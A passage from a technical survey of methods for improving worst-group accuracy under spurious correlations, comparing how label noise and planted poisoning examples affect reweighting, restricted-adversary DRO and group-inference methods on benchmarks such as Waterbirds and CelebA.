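Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains both models at the same time and replaces the yes-or-no error with a ratio of losses. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the first model uses the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the recorded label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q=0.5$, an example at $p=0.9$ keeps 95% of its gradient and one at $p=0.01$ keeps 10%, so the first model concentrates on examples it already finds easy and becomes more biased. The second model gives each example the weight

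$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased model and the second model. If these are 2.0 and 0.5 on a minority example, its weight is 0.8. An easy majority example with losses of 0.1 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.17. The ratio gives some protection against wrong labels, since a mislabelled example with a loss of 5.0 under both models has a weight of only 0.5. But if the second model starts to memorize the wrong label, $\ell_D$ falls and the weight rises towards 1.

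Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu and colleagues in 2023, uses a single trained network as its own first model. It gives each example a weight that rises with the network's loss on it, rather than selecting an error set, and then refits only the last layer. This takes much less compute than training a second network, but Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, object that it makes the search for minority examples depend on the choice of loss.

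There is also a theoretical reason to retrain only the last layer. Zhai and colleagues showed that reweighting can have no lasting effect on a model that fits every example, but a single layer often has too few parameters to fit them all. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) analysed this case for two normally distributed classes and found that weights do work, but need to be larger than the class proportions suggest. For example, with squared loss, one parameter for every five examples and a rare class that makes up 20% of the data, the class proportions suggest giving the rare class a weight of 4, but equalizing the two error rates requires a weight of 7.

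Evidential Alignment uses uncertainty as well as error. In this method, by Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, the last layer produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The model's uncertainty about an input is

$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_k(e_k+1)},$$

which is 1 when there is no evidence for any class and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The method then refits the last layer on held-out data with classes drawn equally often, giving weight 1 to examples that the model classified correctly and weight $u$ to those it misclassified.

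The published formula never gives a misclassified example more weight than a correctly classified one, because $u$ is never above 1. Ye and colleagues nonetheless describe it as upweighting misclassified examples in proportion to their uncertainty. If there are two classes and the model has 18 units of evidence for the wrong class and none for the right one, $u$ is 0.1. The formula would therefore suppress minority examples on which the model is confidently wrong as much as it would suppress wrong labels on easy images.

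The table compares the four methods by worst-group accuracy, as Ye and colleagues report it.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| Evidential Alignment | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% |

Evidential Alignment performs best on all four datasets, and it chooses its settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels. But the uncertainty weights may not explain most of its advantage. The method refits the last layer on half of the validation set, and in the Waterbirds validation set each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Refitting on those images would weaken the spurious correlation with any reasonable weights.

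### How label noise fills the error set

Suppose 10% of the 4,795 Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random, and the first network misclassifies every flipped image. The error set then contains about 480 outliers, twice the number of minority images in the whole training set (240). Of the 258 images in the original error set, about 232 still have correct labels, including 106 from the minority groups. The new error set has about 712 images, and 67% of them are mislabelled. The share that are correctly labelled minority images falls from 46% to 15%.

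Upweighting then makes things much worse. Consider the landbirds on land, nearly all of which the first network classifies correctly. If a fraction $p$ of their labels are wrong, the wrong labels have a total weight proportional to $\lambda p$ and the right ones a weight proportional to $1-p$. The wrong labels dominate when

$$\lambda>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At 10% noise, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones for any λ above 9. With λ = 100, they do so by 11 to 1, and noise of only about 1% is enough to make the wrong labels dominate. The second network would then learn to call landbirds on land "waterbirds".

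*Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) measured how much randomly flipped labels reduce worst-group accuracy. It compared several methods with its own, END, which upweights uncertain examples instead of misclassified ones. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then on CelebA.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
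| ERM | 68.7% / 48.7% | 64.8% / 47.7% | 64.9% / 48.0% | 62.9% / 48.5% |
| LfF | 71.0% / 78.8% | 71.0% / 8.0% | 72.6% / 2.7% | 66.0% / 5.2% |
| JTT | 84.6% / 82.2% | 56.5% / 74.8% | 6.0% / 24.5% | 2.7% / 15.1% |
| END | 82.8% / 82.6% | 84.2% / 79.7% | 83.2% / 81.1% | 81.8% / 77.8% |

ERM barely changes. At 20% noise, JTT's *average* accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network had learned to reverse the labels. The damage at 10% was milder than the calculation predicts, perhaps because tuning selected a smaller λ or the first network had already fitted some of the flipped labels. JTT with λ = 1 is ERM, so a search that includes this value and has clean validation data should avoid the collapse, but only by falling back to ERM.

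LfF held up on Waterbirds and collapsed on CelebA. Its ratio of losses evidently protects against noise in some settings, but not reliably.

### Harmful examples that somebody planted

Unlike random label flips, poisoning is deliberate. An attacker adds examples to the training data to teach a model some harmful behaviour. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted such examples, amounting to 1% or 2% of the training set, and recorded how many JTT selected for upweighting. Across three kinds of attack on Waterbirds and one on CelebA, JTT selected 98% to 100% of the planted examples and 95% to 97% of the smallest group, but only 5% to 10% of the large groups.

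To measure how much this helped the attacker, the researchers also ran JTT after removing all the planted examples from its error set by hand, leaving them in the training data at normal weight. In one attack on CelebA, upweighting the planted examples raised the success rate from 0.3% to 97.7%. Worst-group accuracy was about 79% both times, so someone who checked only that number would not have noticed the attack. In the same kind of attack on Waterbirds, upweighting raised the success rate from 0.5% to 20.4%. AFR also raised the success rate of an attack with 1% of the data planted, from 5.3% under ERM to 14.4%.

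Defences against poisoning have the opposite problem. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested one that deletes training examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. It removed most of the planted examples, but also most of the smallest group. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with the defence and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from deleting minority examples.

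They then used the defence to flag suspicious examples and prevented JTT from upweighting those. Getting the attack's success rate below 1% on Waterbirds this way lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. With a perfect list of the planted examples, JTT achieved over 80% worst-group accuracy with an attack success rate below 1%, so both goals can be met together if the planted examples can be identified.

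### What the impossibility theorem proves

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a theorem about why loss cannot do this. The theorem assumes two classes, one two-valued attribute, and an attacker who creates the harmful examples by flipping labels in the group that is easiest for the first model.

Suppose the model gives the correct class an average probability of 0.98 in the easiest group. When labels in that group are flipped, the recorded label has an average probability of 0.02. The theorem assumes that 0.98 is higher than the average probability of the recorded label on flipped examples from any group. This is equivalent to assuming that every valid group has an average above 0.02, which directly implies that the harmful examples have a lower average than any valid group.

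The rest of the proof extends this from averages to individual examples. It assumes that the probabilities for a harmful example and a valid one are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Let $d$ be half the distance between their means. If the harmful example falls below the midpoint and the valid one above it, the harmful example has the higher loss. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable strays far to one side of its mean, gives each of these events a probability of at least $d^2/(\sigma^2+d^2)$. So

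$$\Pr(\text{harmful example has the higher loss})\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}\Big)^2.$$

If the valid group has an average probability of 0.30, $d$ is 0.14. The bound is then 79% for σ = 0.05, and it reaches 90% only if σ is at most about 0.033. That is very little variation for a minority group, because a first model usually gets some of its members right and others wrong. The assumption of equal variances is also doubtful, since probabilities in the easiest group tend to cluster close to 1. The harmful examples may well have higher losses even when these conditions fail, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

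Under the theorem's assumptions, any rule that selects every example above some loss will select harmful examples before minority ones. However, the theorem doesn't rule out an upper cut-off. If harmful examples nearly always have higher losses than valid ones, one could discard the examples with the highest losses, as DORO does, and upweight those with the next highest. The theorem's assumptions exclude the harder case, in which the first model uses only the background and so gives landbirds on land with flipped labels the same loss as valid waterbirds on land.

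Nor does the theorem apply to methods that use something besides the loss. (Bitrate-constrained DRO, for example, limits how complicated a rule can pick out the upweighted examples.)

### Uncertain examples instead of misclassified ones

Oh and colleagues base END on the entropy of the first model's prediction, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy is highest when the model gives every class equal probability. It does not depend on the recorded label, so if the model has not memorized the labels and the label errors are random, high-entropy examples are no more likely than others to be mislabelled. At 10% noise, about 30 of 300 high-entropy images would have wrong labels, and upweighting them would leave the overall noise at 10%. In the JTT calculation above, two thirds of the error set was mislabelled.

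They prove a version of this for a linear model trained on unlimited data with many independent two-valued features, each at least somewhat associated with the class. With high probability, the examples with the highest entropy have features that are unusual for their true class, and this holds at any noise rate below one half. The theorem treats every informative feature as a potential spurious cue, so it doesn't distinguish a waterbird on an unusual background from an unusual-looking waterbird.

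Real networks can break the argument in two ways. They may memorize wrong labels, and they may be confidently wrong about the minority. A network that gives a waterbird on land a 98% probability of being a landbird has the same entropy, about 0.10, as it does on an ordinary landbird at 98%, so END would miss that image. Oh and colleagues therefore change how they train the first network:

- They replace cross-entropy with the loss $2-2p$, which never exceeds 2 and has almost no gradient on confidently wrong predictions, so the network has little reason to fit wrong labels.
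- They add a penalty on confident predictions.
- They average the predictions of several snapshots of the network, taken while training with added random noise.

The method then upweights the examples with the highest entropy and trains a second network with ordinary ERM. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, up to 30% of the selected images were from minority groups, which make up 5% of the training set. Adding 30% label noise changed END's worst-group accuracy by only one point, although JTT was slightly better with clean labels.

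Oh and colleagues also tested END on measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, which contain natural experimental noise. On one of these datasets, the worst-group squared error was 0.86 for ERM, 0.79 for END and 1.20 for a method that upweights the examples with the highest losses. The difference between ERM and END is small compared with the variation between runs, but upweighting high-loss examples clearly did not help.

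### Removing outliers from the error set

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, keep JTT's error set but remove some examples before upweighting it. They take the features $x$ that the first network computes just before its final outputs, and measure how far each example lies from the mean $\mu_y$ of its recorded class:

$$M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^\top\Sigma_y^{-1}(x-\mu_y)},$$

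where $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the class. Dividing by the covariance means that a given distance counts for more in directions where the class varies little. Examples beyond a threshold stay in the training data but are not upweighted.

The experiments used the annotation errors already in two text datasets, with no artificial noise added. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 72.0% for ERM, 75.5% for JTT and 77.3% with the filter. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against evidence, the filter left worst-group accuracy about the same (50.5% without, 50.2% with) but raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4%.

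Chen and colleagues checked samples of 100 examples by hand. On FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the outliers and one among the other examples. On MultiNLI, they found ten and four. A large distance is therefore some evidence of a wrong label, but most of the outliers were labelled correctly. Whether the filter harms the minority depends on how many minority examples it treats as outliers. On MultiNLI, it removed few or no examples from the worst group. On FEVER, it removed mostly claims that the evidence supports, the class that includes the worst group (supported claims that contain a negation). This may be why worst-group accuracy did not improve on FEVER.

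### RAD and a vote among neighbours

Regularized annotation of domains (RAD), a method from Stromberg and colleagues, fits a linear classifier to the features of a trained network, with a strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the few features left are meant to be the spurious ones. RAD treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as the minority and refits the network's last layer with extra weight on them. Penalizing squared weights in the first step instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but hardly changed it on Waterbirds.

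Their original concern was errors in group labels. Suppose two minority groups each make up 2.5% of the data, and 10% of the attribute labels (such as the background) are wrong. Each group then appears to make up

$$0.9\times2.5\%+0.1\times47.5\%=7\%$$

of the data, and only about a third of its apparent members belong there. Upweighting it mostly upweights the majority. RAD ignores the attribute labels, so these errors cannot affect it, and with 10% of the gender labels wrong on CelebA it did better than methods that used them.

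Wrong class labels can affect RAD, however, because it uses class labels to identify the first model's errors. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) adds a correction step before RAD, which gives each example the majority label of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If all the neighbours have the same true class and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority label is wrong about 1.2% of the time with 11 neighbours and about 0.1% with 21.

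The table shows the effect on RAD and on SELF, a related method that refits the last layer using only the misclassified examples with the highest losses. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then on CelebA.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% / 83.5% | 7.6% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 60.0% | 0.7% / 60.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% / 83.9% | 79.3% / 81.8% | 50.7% / 0% | 19.5% / 0% |
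| SELF with correction | 92.7% / 83.5% | 89.6% / 73.0% | 88.2% / 75.8% | 82.4% / 74.0% |
| RAD with correction | 90.9% / 83.9% | 90.7% / 83.2% | 89.9% / 82.3% | 86.9% / 79.5% |

On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, the method that relies most on high losses failed almost completely, but a vote among neighbours restored nearly all of its accuracy. With 30% noise, corrected RAD even did better than upweighting with perfect group labels (84.8%), because group labels don't correct wrong class labels.

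RAD with correction has higher worst-group accuracy than END on both datasets at every noise level, but it was tested under easier conditions. For END, Oh and colleagues added noise to the data that trained the whole network. For RAD, Stromberg and colleagues trained the network on clean labels, added noise only to the held-out data used to refit the last layer, and kept a clean set for choosing settings. They cite evidence that features are fairly robust to label noise, which suggests that the correction could still work if the network were trained on noisy labels.

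The vote also requires features that group examples by class more than by background. If the nearest neighbours of waterbirds on land are mostly landbirds on land, the vote will change the waterbirds' correct labels to "landbird" before RAD can identify them as a minority. This is less likely in the Waterbirds test, because half the waterbirds in the held-out data are on land and can vote for one another. On CelebA, where blond men are rare in the held-out data too, corrected RAD still had a worst-group accuracy of 83.2% at 10% noise, so the vote did no serious damage there.

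Systematic label errors are harder to correct. If a network is trained on meadowlarks labelled "waterbird", it may represent them much like real waterbirds, and a vote among their nearest neighbours would then keep the wrong label.

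## Restricting which examples the adversary can single out

A wrong label that nobody corrects does less harm if training cannot raise its weight without also raising the weight of the correctly labelled examples that resemble it. This idea leads to another family of methods, which are easiest to describe if we treat DRO as a game. The learner chooses the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss, and the adversary chooses the weights to raise it:

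$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

Methods differ in the set $\mathcal W$ of weights that the adversary may choose. In CVaR, it can single out isolated errors, while in group DRO it must give all members of a group the same weight. An intermediate option that needs no group labels is to require $w_i=f(x_i,y_i)$, where $f$ is in a class $\mathcal F$ of simple functions of the input and the recorded label. Members of a minority group share features that such a function can use to single them out, while randomly mislabelled examples have little in common.

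A group is computationally identifiable if some function in $\mathcal F$ equals 1 on its members and 0 on everyone else, so a richer $\mathcal F$ makes more groups identifiable. The term comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), a paper about making predictions accurate for every subpopulation that a chosen class of functions can pick out.

### One binary feature and ten flipped labels

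Suppose that in the dataset of 1,000 examples, a binary feature $b$ is 1 for the 50 minority examples and 0 for the rest, and that we flip ten labels at random. The table shows the case where all ten are in the majority, which has about a 60% chance of happening. Both adversaries can give each example a maximum weight of 20 (α = 0.05), but the restricted one can use only $b$ to set weights.

| Examples | Number | Loss | Weight share, unrestricted | Weight share, restricted |
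|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | 940 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Majority, flipped label | 10 | 5.0 | 20% | 0% |
| Minority | 50 | 2.0 | 80% | 100% |

The restricted adversary can only compare average losses, which are 0.15 where $b=0$, including the examples with flipped labels, and 2.0 where $b=1$. It therefore puts all the weight on the minority, $b=1$. If one of the examples with flipped labels were in the minority, it would get 2% of the weight.

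This protection depends on keeping $\mathcal F$ small. If ten irrelevant binary features are added, their combinations divide the data into 1,024 cells with about one example each. A function that can treat every cell differently can then single out individual examples almost as freely as CVaR. Description length is one way to measure this freedom. Specifying ten arbitrary examples out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while specifying one of 16 binary features takes four bits.

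### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, made the adversary a second model. Their method, ARL, repeats these steps:

1. The adversary computes a score $f_\phi(x_i,y_i)$ between 0 and 1 for each example from its features and recorded label. The loss is not one of its inputs.
2. A normalization turns the scores into weights:
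$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$
3. The learner updates its parameters to lower $\sum_i\lambda_i\ell_i$.
4. The adversary updates φ to raise the same sum.

The weights average 2 and are never below 1, so every example keeps at least half the share of the total weight it would have under ERM. If the adversary above scored the minority 1 and everyone else 0, each minority example would have a weight of 21 and the minority would have 52.5% of the total. But the formula doesn't cap individual weights as CVaR does, so an adversary that could score examples individually could put half the total weight on a single one. The method therefore has to rely on a simple adversary to resist outliers. Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more expressive adversary risks overfitting to outliers, and they found that a linear one worked best on their small datasets.

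They tested ARL on Adult (predicting high incomes from census records), LSAC (predicting which law students pass the bar exam) and COMPAS. Each group is a combination of race and sex. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Each cell gives the lowest AUC of any group, then the AUC of the smallest group.

| Method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
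|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.867 / 0.875 | 0.790 / 0.824 | 0.674 / 0.774 |
| Chi-square DRO, original tuning | 0.843 / 0.891 | 0.638 / 0.677 | 0.572 / 0.593 |
| Chi-square DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 / 0.933 | 0.683 / 0.729 | 0.616 / 0.704 |
| ARL | 0.881 / 0.942 | 0.798 / 0.832 | 0.658 / 0.785 |

ARL, whose settings were chosen by overall AUC without group labels, did better than DRO on all three datasets. On Adult and LSAC it also beat both ERM and fixed weights based on each person's true group. On COMPAS it had no clear advantage over ERM.

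Lahoti and colleagues offer noisy labels and hard-to-identify groups as explanations for the COMPAS results. A linear model could predict race from the other features and the label with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These accuracies are hard to interpret without the group sizes, because if nine in ten people are white, always answering "white" is right 90% of the time. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the paper, also wanted a clearer explanation of why race is not identifiable in COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues believe the data contain some demographic signal, but too little to predict the groups well.

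The label noise test was less encouraging. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped random labels in the Adult dataset, ARL and DRO with α = 0.2 performed almost equally well for women until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, when DRO fell well behind. They conclude that both methods are sensitive to wrong labels, because neither can distinguish them from the model's genuine mistakes.

The learned weights suggest that ARL helps partly by balancing the classes. On Adult, the adversary upweighted misclassified examples, but it also upweighted high earners (23% of the data) even when the model already classified them correctly. The adversary receives the recorded label as an input, so "everyone with label 1" is among the simplest groups it can find.

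### An adversary that learns slowly

A neural adversary can represent very complicated functions, so it could in principle reproduce CVaR. One explanation for why it doesn't is that it isn't trained for long enough. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) represents the adversary as a generative model of the data. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) replaced this with a network that only outputs weights, which is easier to train and also works for images. The weights in each batch are proportional to $e^{f_\psi(x,y)}$, with a penalty for uneven weights, and the learner and adversary update at the same time.

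In a small simulation, Michel and colleagues let the adversary take extra steps between the learner's updates. Worst-group accuracy fell, and fell further with larger adversaries. They suggest that simultaneous updates keep the adversary from reaching the unrestricted solution, so the restriction would depend on the training schedule as well as the network.

They tested the effect of label noise on BiasedSST, a set of film reviews in which the word "So," at the start usually goes with a positive label. When they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, average accuracy fell by about 20 points for CVaR and similar methods, but by about five points for their method. With two classes, about half of the random replacements match the original label, so only about 5% of the labels were wrong.

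For the image experiments, they chose settings by testing saved models against saved adversaries, which requires no group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.3% for ERM, 44.7% for CVaR and 73.5% for their method. But unrestricted DRO with a Kullback–Leibler penalty reached 72.2%, so the restriction made little difference there. On CelebA, their method reached 55.8%, compared with 43.3% for the same unrestricted DRO and 89.2% for group DRO.

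### A limit on description length

Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, made the adversary's simplicity an explicit part of the objective. They fix a prior distribution π over weighting functions before seeing the data. The adversary then chooses a distribution $\delta$ over those functions, and its weights are the average under $\delta$. The constraint is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta\,\|\,\pi)\le\gamma,$$

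where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much extra information it takes to describe $\delta$ to someone who already knows π, so a small γ allows only functions with short descriptions. If the functions are linear and π is a normal distribution centred on zero, the divergence is the squared length of the coefficient vector, up to a constant. Limiting the bitrate then means limiting the size of the coefficients.

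Applied to CVaR, the constraint gives

$$\min_{\theta,\eta}\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W(\gamma)}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i w(x_i,y_i)\,(\ell_i-\eta)\Big\},\qquad 0\le w\le1.$$

If $w$ could be any function, the adversary would set it to 1 wherever the loss exceeds η and 0 elsewhere, which recovers CVaR's dual formula. A restricted adversary can't select examples by their losses that precisely.

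In practice, the limit becomes a penalty. The adversary takes the features from just before the learner's final layer and has a separate function for each recorded label. One version is linear with a penalty on squared coefficients. The other passes the features through a noisy code and penalizes the information in it. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the features and losses on a batch.
2. Update the learner on the losses, multiplied by the adversary's current weights.
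3. Update the adversary to raise the average of $w(\ell-\eta)$ minus its penalty. On Waterbirds and CelebA, η is set so that about 5% of the losses lie above it.

The statistical guarantee covers losses between 0 and $M$ and learners with $d$ parameters. With probability at least $1-p$, the trained model's restricted worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable by at most order

$$\frac M\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\gamma+d\log n+\log(1/p)}{n}},$$

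leaving out some logarithmic terms. A simpler adversary therefore makes the worst case easier to estimate. But ResNet-50, the image network in the experiments, has more than 20 million parameters, so with 4,795 Waterbirds images the $d$ term makes the bound vacuous whatever γ is. The theorem also measures the worst case on the contaminated distribution. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that if the adversary can still separate mislabelled examples, they may dominate that worst case and the learner may memorize them.

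### What bitrate-constrained DRO upweights

The table gives worst-group accuracy without added noise. Setlur and colleagues tuned the methods using group labels on a validation set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0% | 46.9% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 64.7% |
| Class reweighting | 85.8% | 80.4% |
| JTT | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Bitrate-constrained, noisy code | 86.3% | 80.9% |
| Bitrate-constrained, linear | 86.4% | 80.4% |
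| Group DRO | 91.1% | 88.4% |

Restricting the adversary works much better than CVaR, but giving the two classes equal weight works almost as well. The main evidence for the method is therefore its performance on noisy data. When Setlur and colleagues flipped random training labels on both datasets, their method had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than JTT and CVaR.

They also checked which examples each method upweighted. They took the 10% with the highest weights as the predicted minority and measured precision (the share of these examples that belong to the minority) and recall (the share of the minority they include). On Waterbirds, precision can't exceed 50%, because the minority groups make up only 5% of the data. Their method had higher precision than CVaR throughout training. By the end, it also had higher precision than JTT, with similar recall. With a weaker penalty, both measures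 moved towards CVaR's.

In a simulation with label noise, each example had a core feature that indicated the true class, a spurious feature that usually agreed with it, and many random features that a large model could use to memorize examples. JTT mostly upweighted examples with flipped labels, and its second model memorized them. A linear adversary, penalized so that it could use only a few features, upweighted the minority examples instead, and the learner learned to rely on the core feature.

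### How the recorded label exposes outliers

I think the argument that simple functions cannot find random label errors is too strong when those functions can also use the recorded label. If the core feature cleanly identifies the true class, the single rule "the label is positive but the core feature is negative" describes flipped examples. Random label errors form a pattern in the features and label together, even though they have none in the features alone.

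The same applies to the linear adversary on image features. In a two-class network with a linear final layer, the loss for a given recorded label depends on a single linear function of the features. "Loss above η" is therefore also a linear rule, and without the penalty on its coefficients, the adversary could select exactly the same examples as CVaR. The penalty steers the adversary towards features that vary widely, such as the background, because small coefficients on them can produce large differences in weight.

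Even an adversary that uses only background and label would have trouble on Waterbirds, because flipped labels turn landbirds on land into apparent waterbirds on land. That group is still simple to define, but at 10% label noise about 87% of it is mislabelled. Something else must therefore explain the good results with label noise. A strong penalty may keep the weights fairly even, which would make training more like ERM, and ERM tolerates random flips well. Measuring how many of the upweighted Waterbirds images had flipped labels would help to settle this.

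If the label were removed from the adversary's inputs, its weights would depend only on the image and, like END's entropy scores, would not favour randomly flipped labels. But the adversary would then have to recognize the birds itself to find waterbirds on land. If it could use only the background, it would have to give all 3,554 land images the same weight, and only 56 of those show waterbirds.

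Two related methods make it harder for the adversary to single out individual examples, but they do not remove this problem. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) trains the adversary to sort examples into groups, and the learner minimizes the worst group's loss. People who examined the groups could recognize patterns, such as hats and sunglasses on people without blond hair. But the adversary receives each example's recorded label and predictions from a model that did not train on that example. These inputs reveal the example's loss, so the adversary could put mislabeled examples in a group of their own.

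*Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Liu and Li, 2024) extends ARL by spreading each example's weight over the $K$ examples with the most similar last-layer gradients. With $K=20$ and ten outliers, at least 11 of each outlier's neighbours are valid, which dilutes its weight. With 100 similar outliers, all of an outlier's 20 neighbours could be outliers too.

### Patterned noise and hidden minorities

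A restricted adversary also has trouble when noise is concentrated in one group. Suppose the ten flipped labels all belong to 50 majority examples that share a second feature. Their average loss is $(10\times5.0+40\times0.1)/50=1.08$, below the minority's 2.0, so an adversary that can use either feature still starts with the minority. But as the learner improves on the minority, the adversary switches to the noisy group. With 20% of its labels flipped at random, that group's loss can't fall below about 0.50, so the method has the same problem as group DRO. Jo and colleagues call this subgroup-concentrated label noise and report that it badly damages even a method built to handle wrong labels. Their own method compares each image only with validation images of the same class, so a landbird labelled "waterbird" should be a poor match and get little weight.

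Label errors are an even worse problem when they have a visible cause. If the ten wrong labels all belong to a distinctive species such as the meadowlark, an adversary that can use both the species and $b$ can give those ten examples 20% of the weight and the minority 80%, as the unrestricted adversary did. A stricter limit on complexity wouldn't reliably help, because the species may be easier to describe than the minority.

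The opposite problem arises when no feature clearly marks the minority. Suppose $b$ is 1 for 40 of the 50 minority examples and also for 95 majority examples. If the adversary puts all the weight on these 135 examples, the minority gets 30% of the weight, still six times its share under ERM. But the ten unmarked minority examples get no weight. If the marker is equally common in both groups, the minority's share stays at 5%. An adversary too weak to use any feature must weight every example equally, so training reduces to ERM.

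## Inferring groups from features, gradients and parameter sensitivity

Methods with a restricted adversary search for the minority during training. Other methods sort every example into a pseudo-group beforehand, then run group DRO or sample the pseudo-groups equally often, as they would with human-labelled groups. Training then can't single out an individual bad example, so the harm from outliers depends on which pseudo-groups they end up in.

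### Clustering a network's features

A network's prediction depends only on its internal features. If it does better on one part of a class than on another, the features of the two parts must therefore differ. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, use this fact in a method called George:

1. Train a network with ERM and compute its features just before the final layer.
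2. Within each class, compress the features to a few dimensions and cluster them.
3. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

George chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which tend to be the ones with low accuracy. George therefore splits the data more finely than the score suggests and filters out clusters that look spurious. Searching for small clusters also makes a batch of similar bad examples more likely to become a group.

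On Waterbirds, George raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, even though its clusters were impure. The cluster that best matched waterbirds on land contained 91% of them, but they made up only 19% of its members. This cluster is still useful because, if group DRO put all its weight on it, waterbirds on land would have 19% of the weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM.

When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the network's own features on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to only 53.7%, compared with 89.3% with true group labels. Blond men made up 14% of the cluster that best matched them. With features from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, that share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. On the other datasets, however, the pretrained features did worse than the network's own.

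The clusters can also reveal groups that nobody has labelled. In a dataset of skin lesions, many benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, George further split the benign images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. Group DRO did not improve performance on this dataset, but the clusters showed where the model was weak. George also picked out the harmful examples that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues planted, so it is no better than JTT at excluding bad data.

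### The partition on which a first model is least stable

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) looks for groups that expose a first model's reliance on a spurious correlation. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from the idea that a good representation $\Phi(x)$ should mean the same thing everywhere:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2],$$

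where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two parts of the data, called environments. EIIL searches for the split that violates this condition most. For a model that uses only the background, they prove that the worst split separates examples whose label agrees with the background from those whose label doesn't. On Waterbirds, that would put exactly the two minority groups in one environment.

To find a split, EIIL freezes the first model and gives each example a probability of belonging to each environment. It then imagines multiplying the model's scores by a number $w$, and adjusts the probabilities so that the loss in each environment is as sensitive as possible to changes in $w$ around 1. With two classes, labels $y=\pm1$ and score $s$, one example contributes

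$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log\big(1+e^{-wys}\big)\Big|_{w=1}=\frac{-ys}{1+e^{ys}}.$$

This is negative when the model is right, because more confidence would lower the loss, and positive when it is wrong. The two cancel if they share an environment, so the best split puts all the correct predictions in one environment and all the errors in the other. At its optimum, EIIL therefore finds the same error set as JTT, which groups mislabeled examples with minority examples. The search may not reach that optimum, but on CivilComments a simplified version did separate errors from correct predictions.

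Group DRO on the inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% using the true groups. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% using the true groups.

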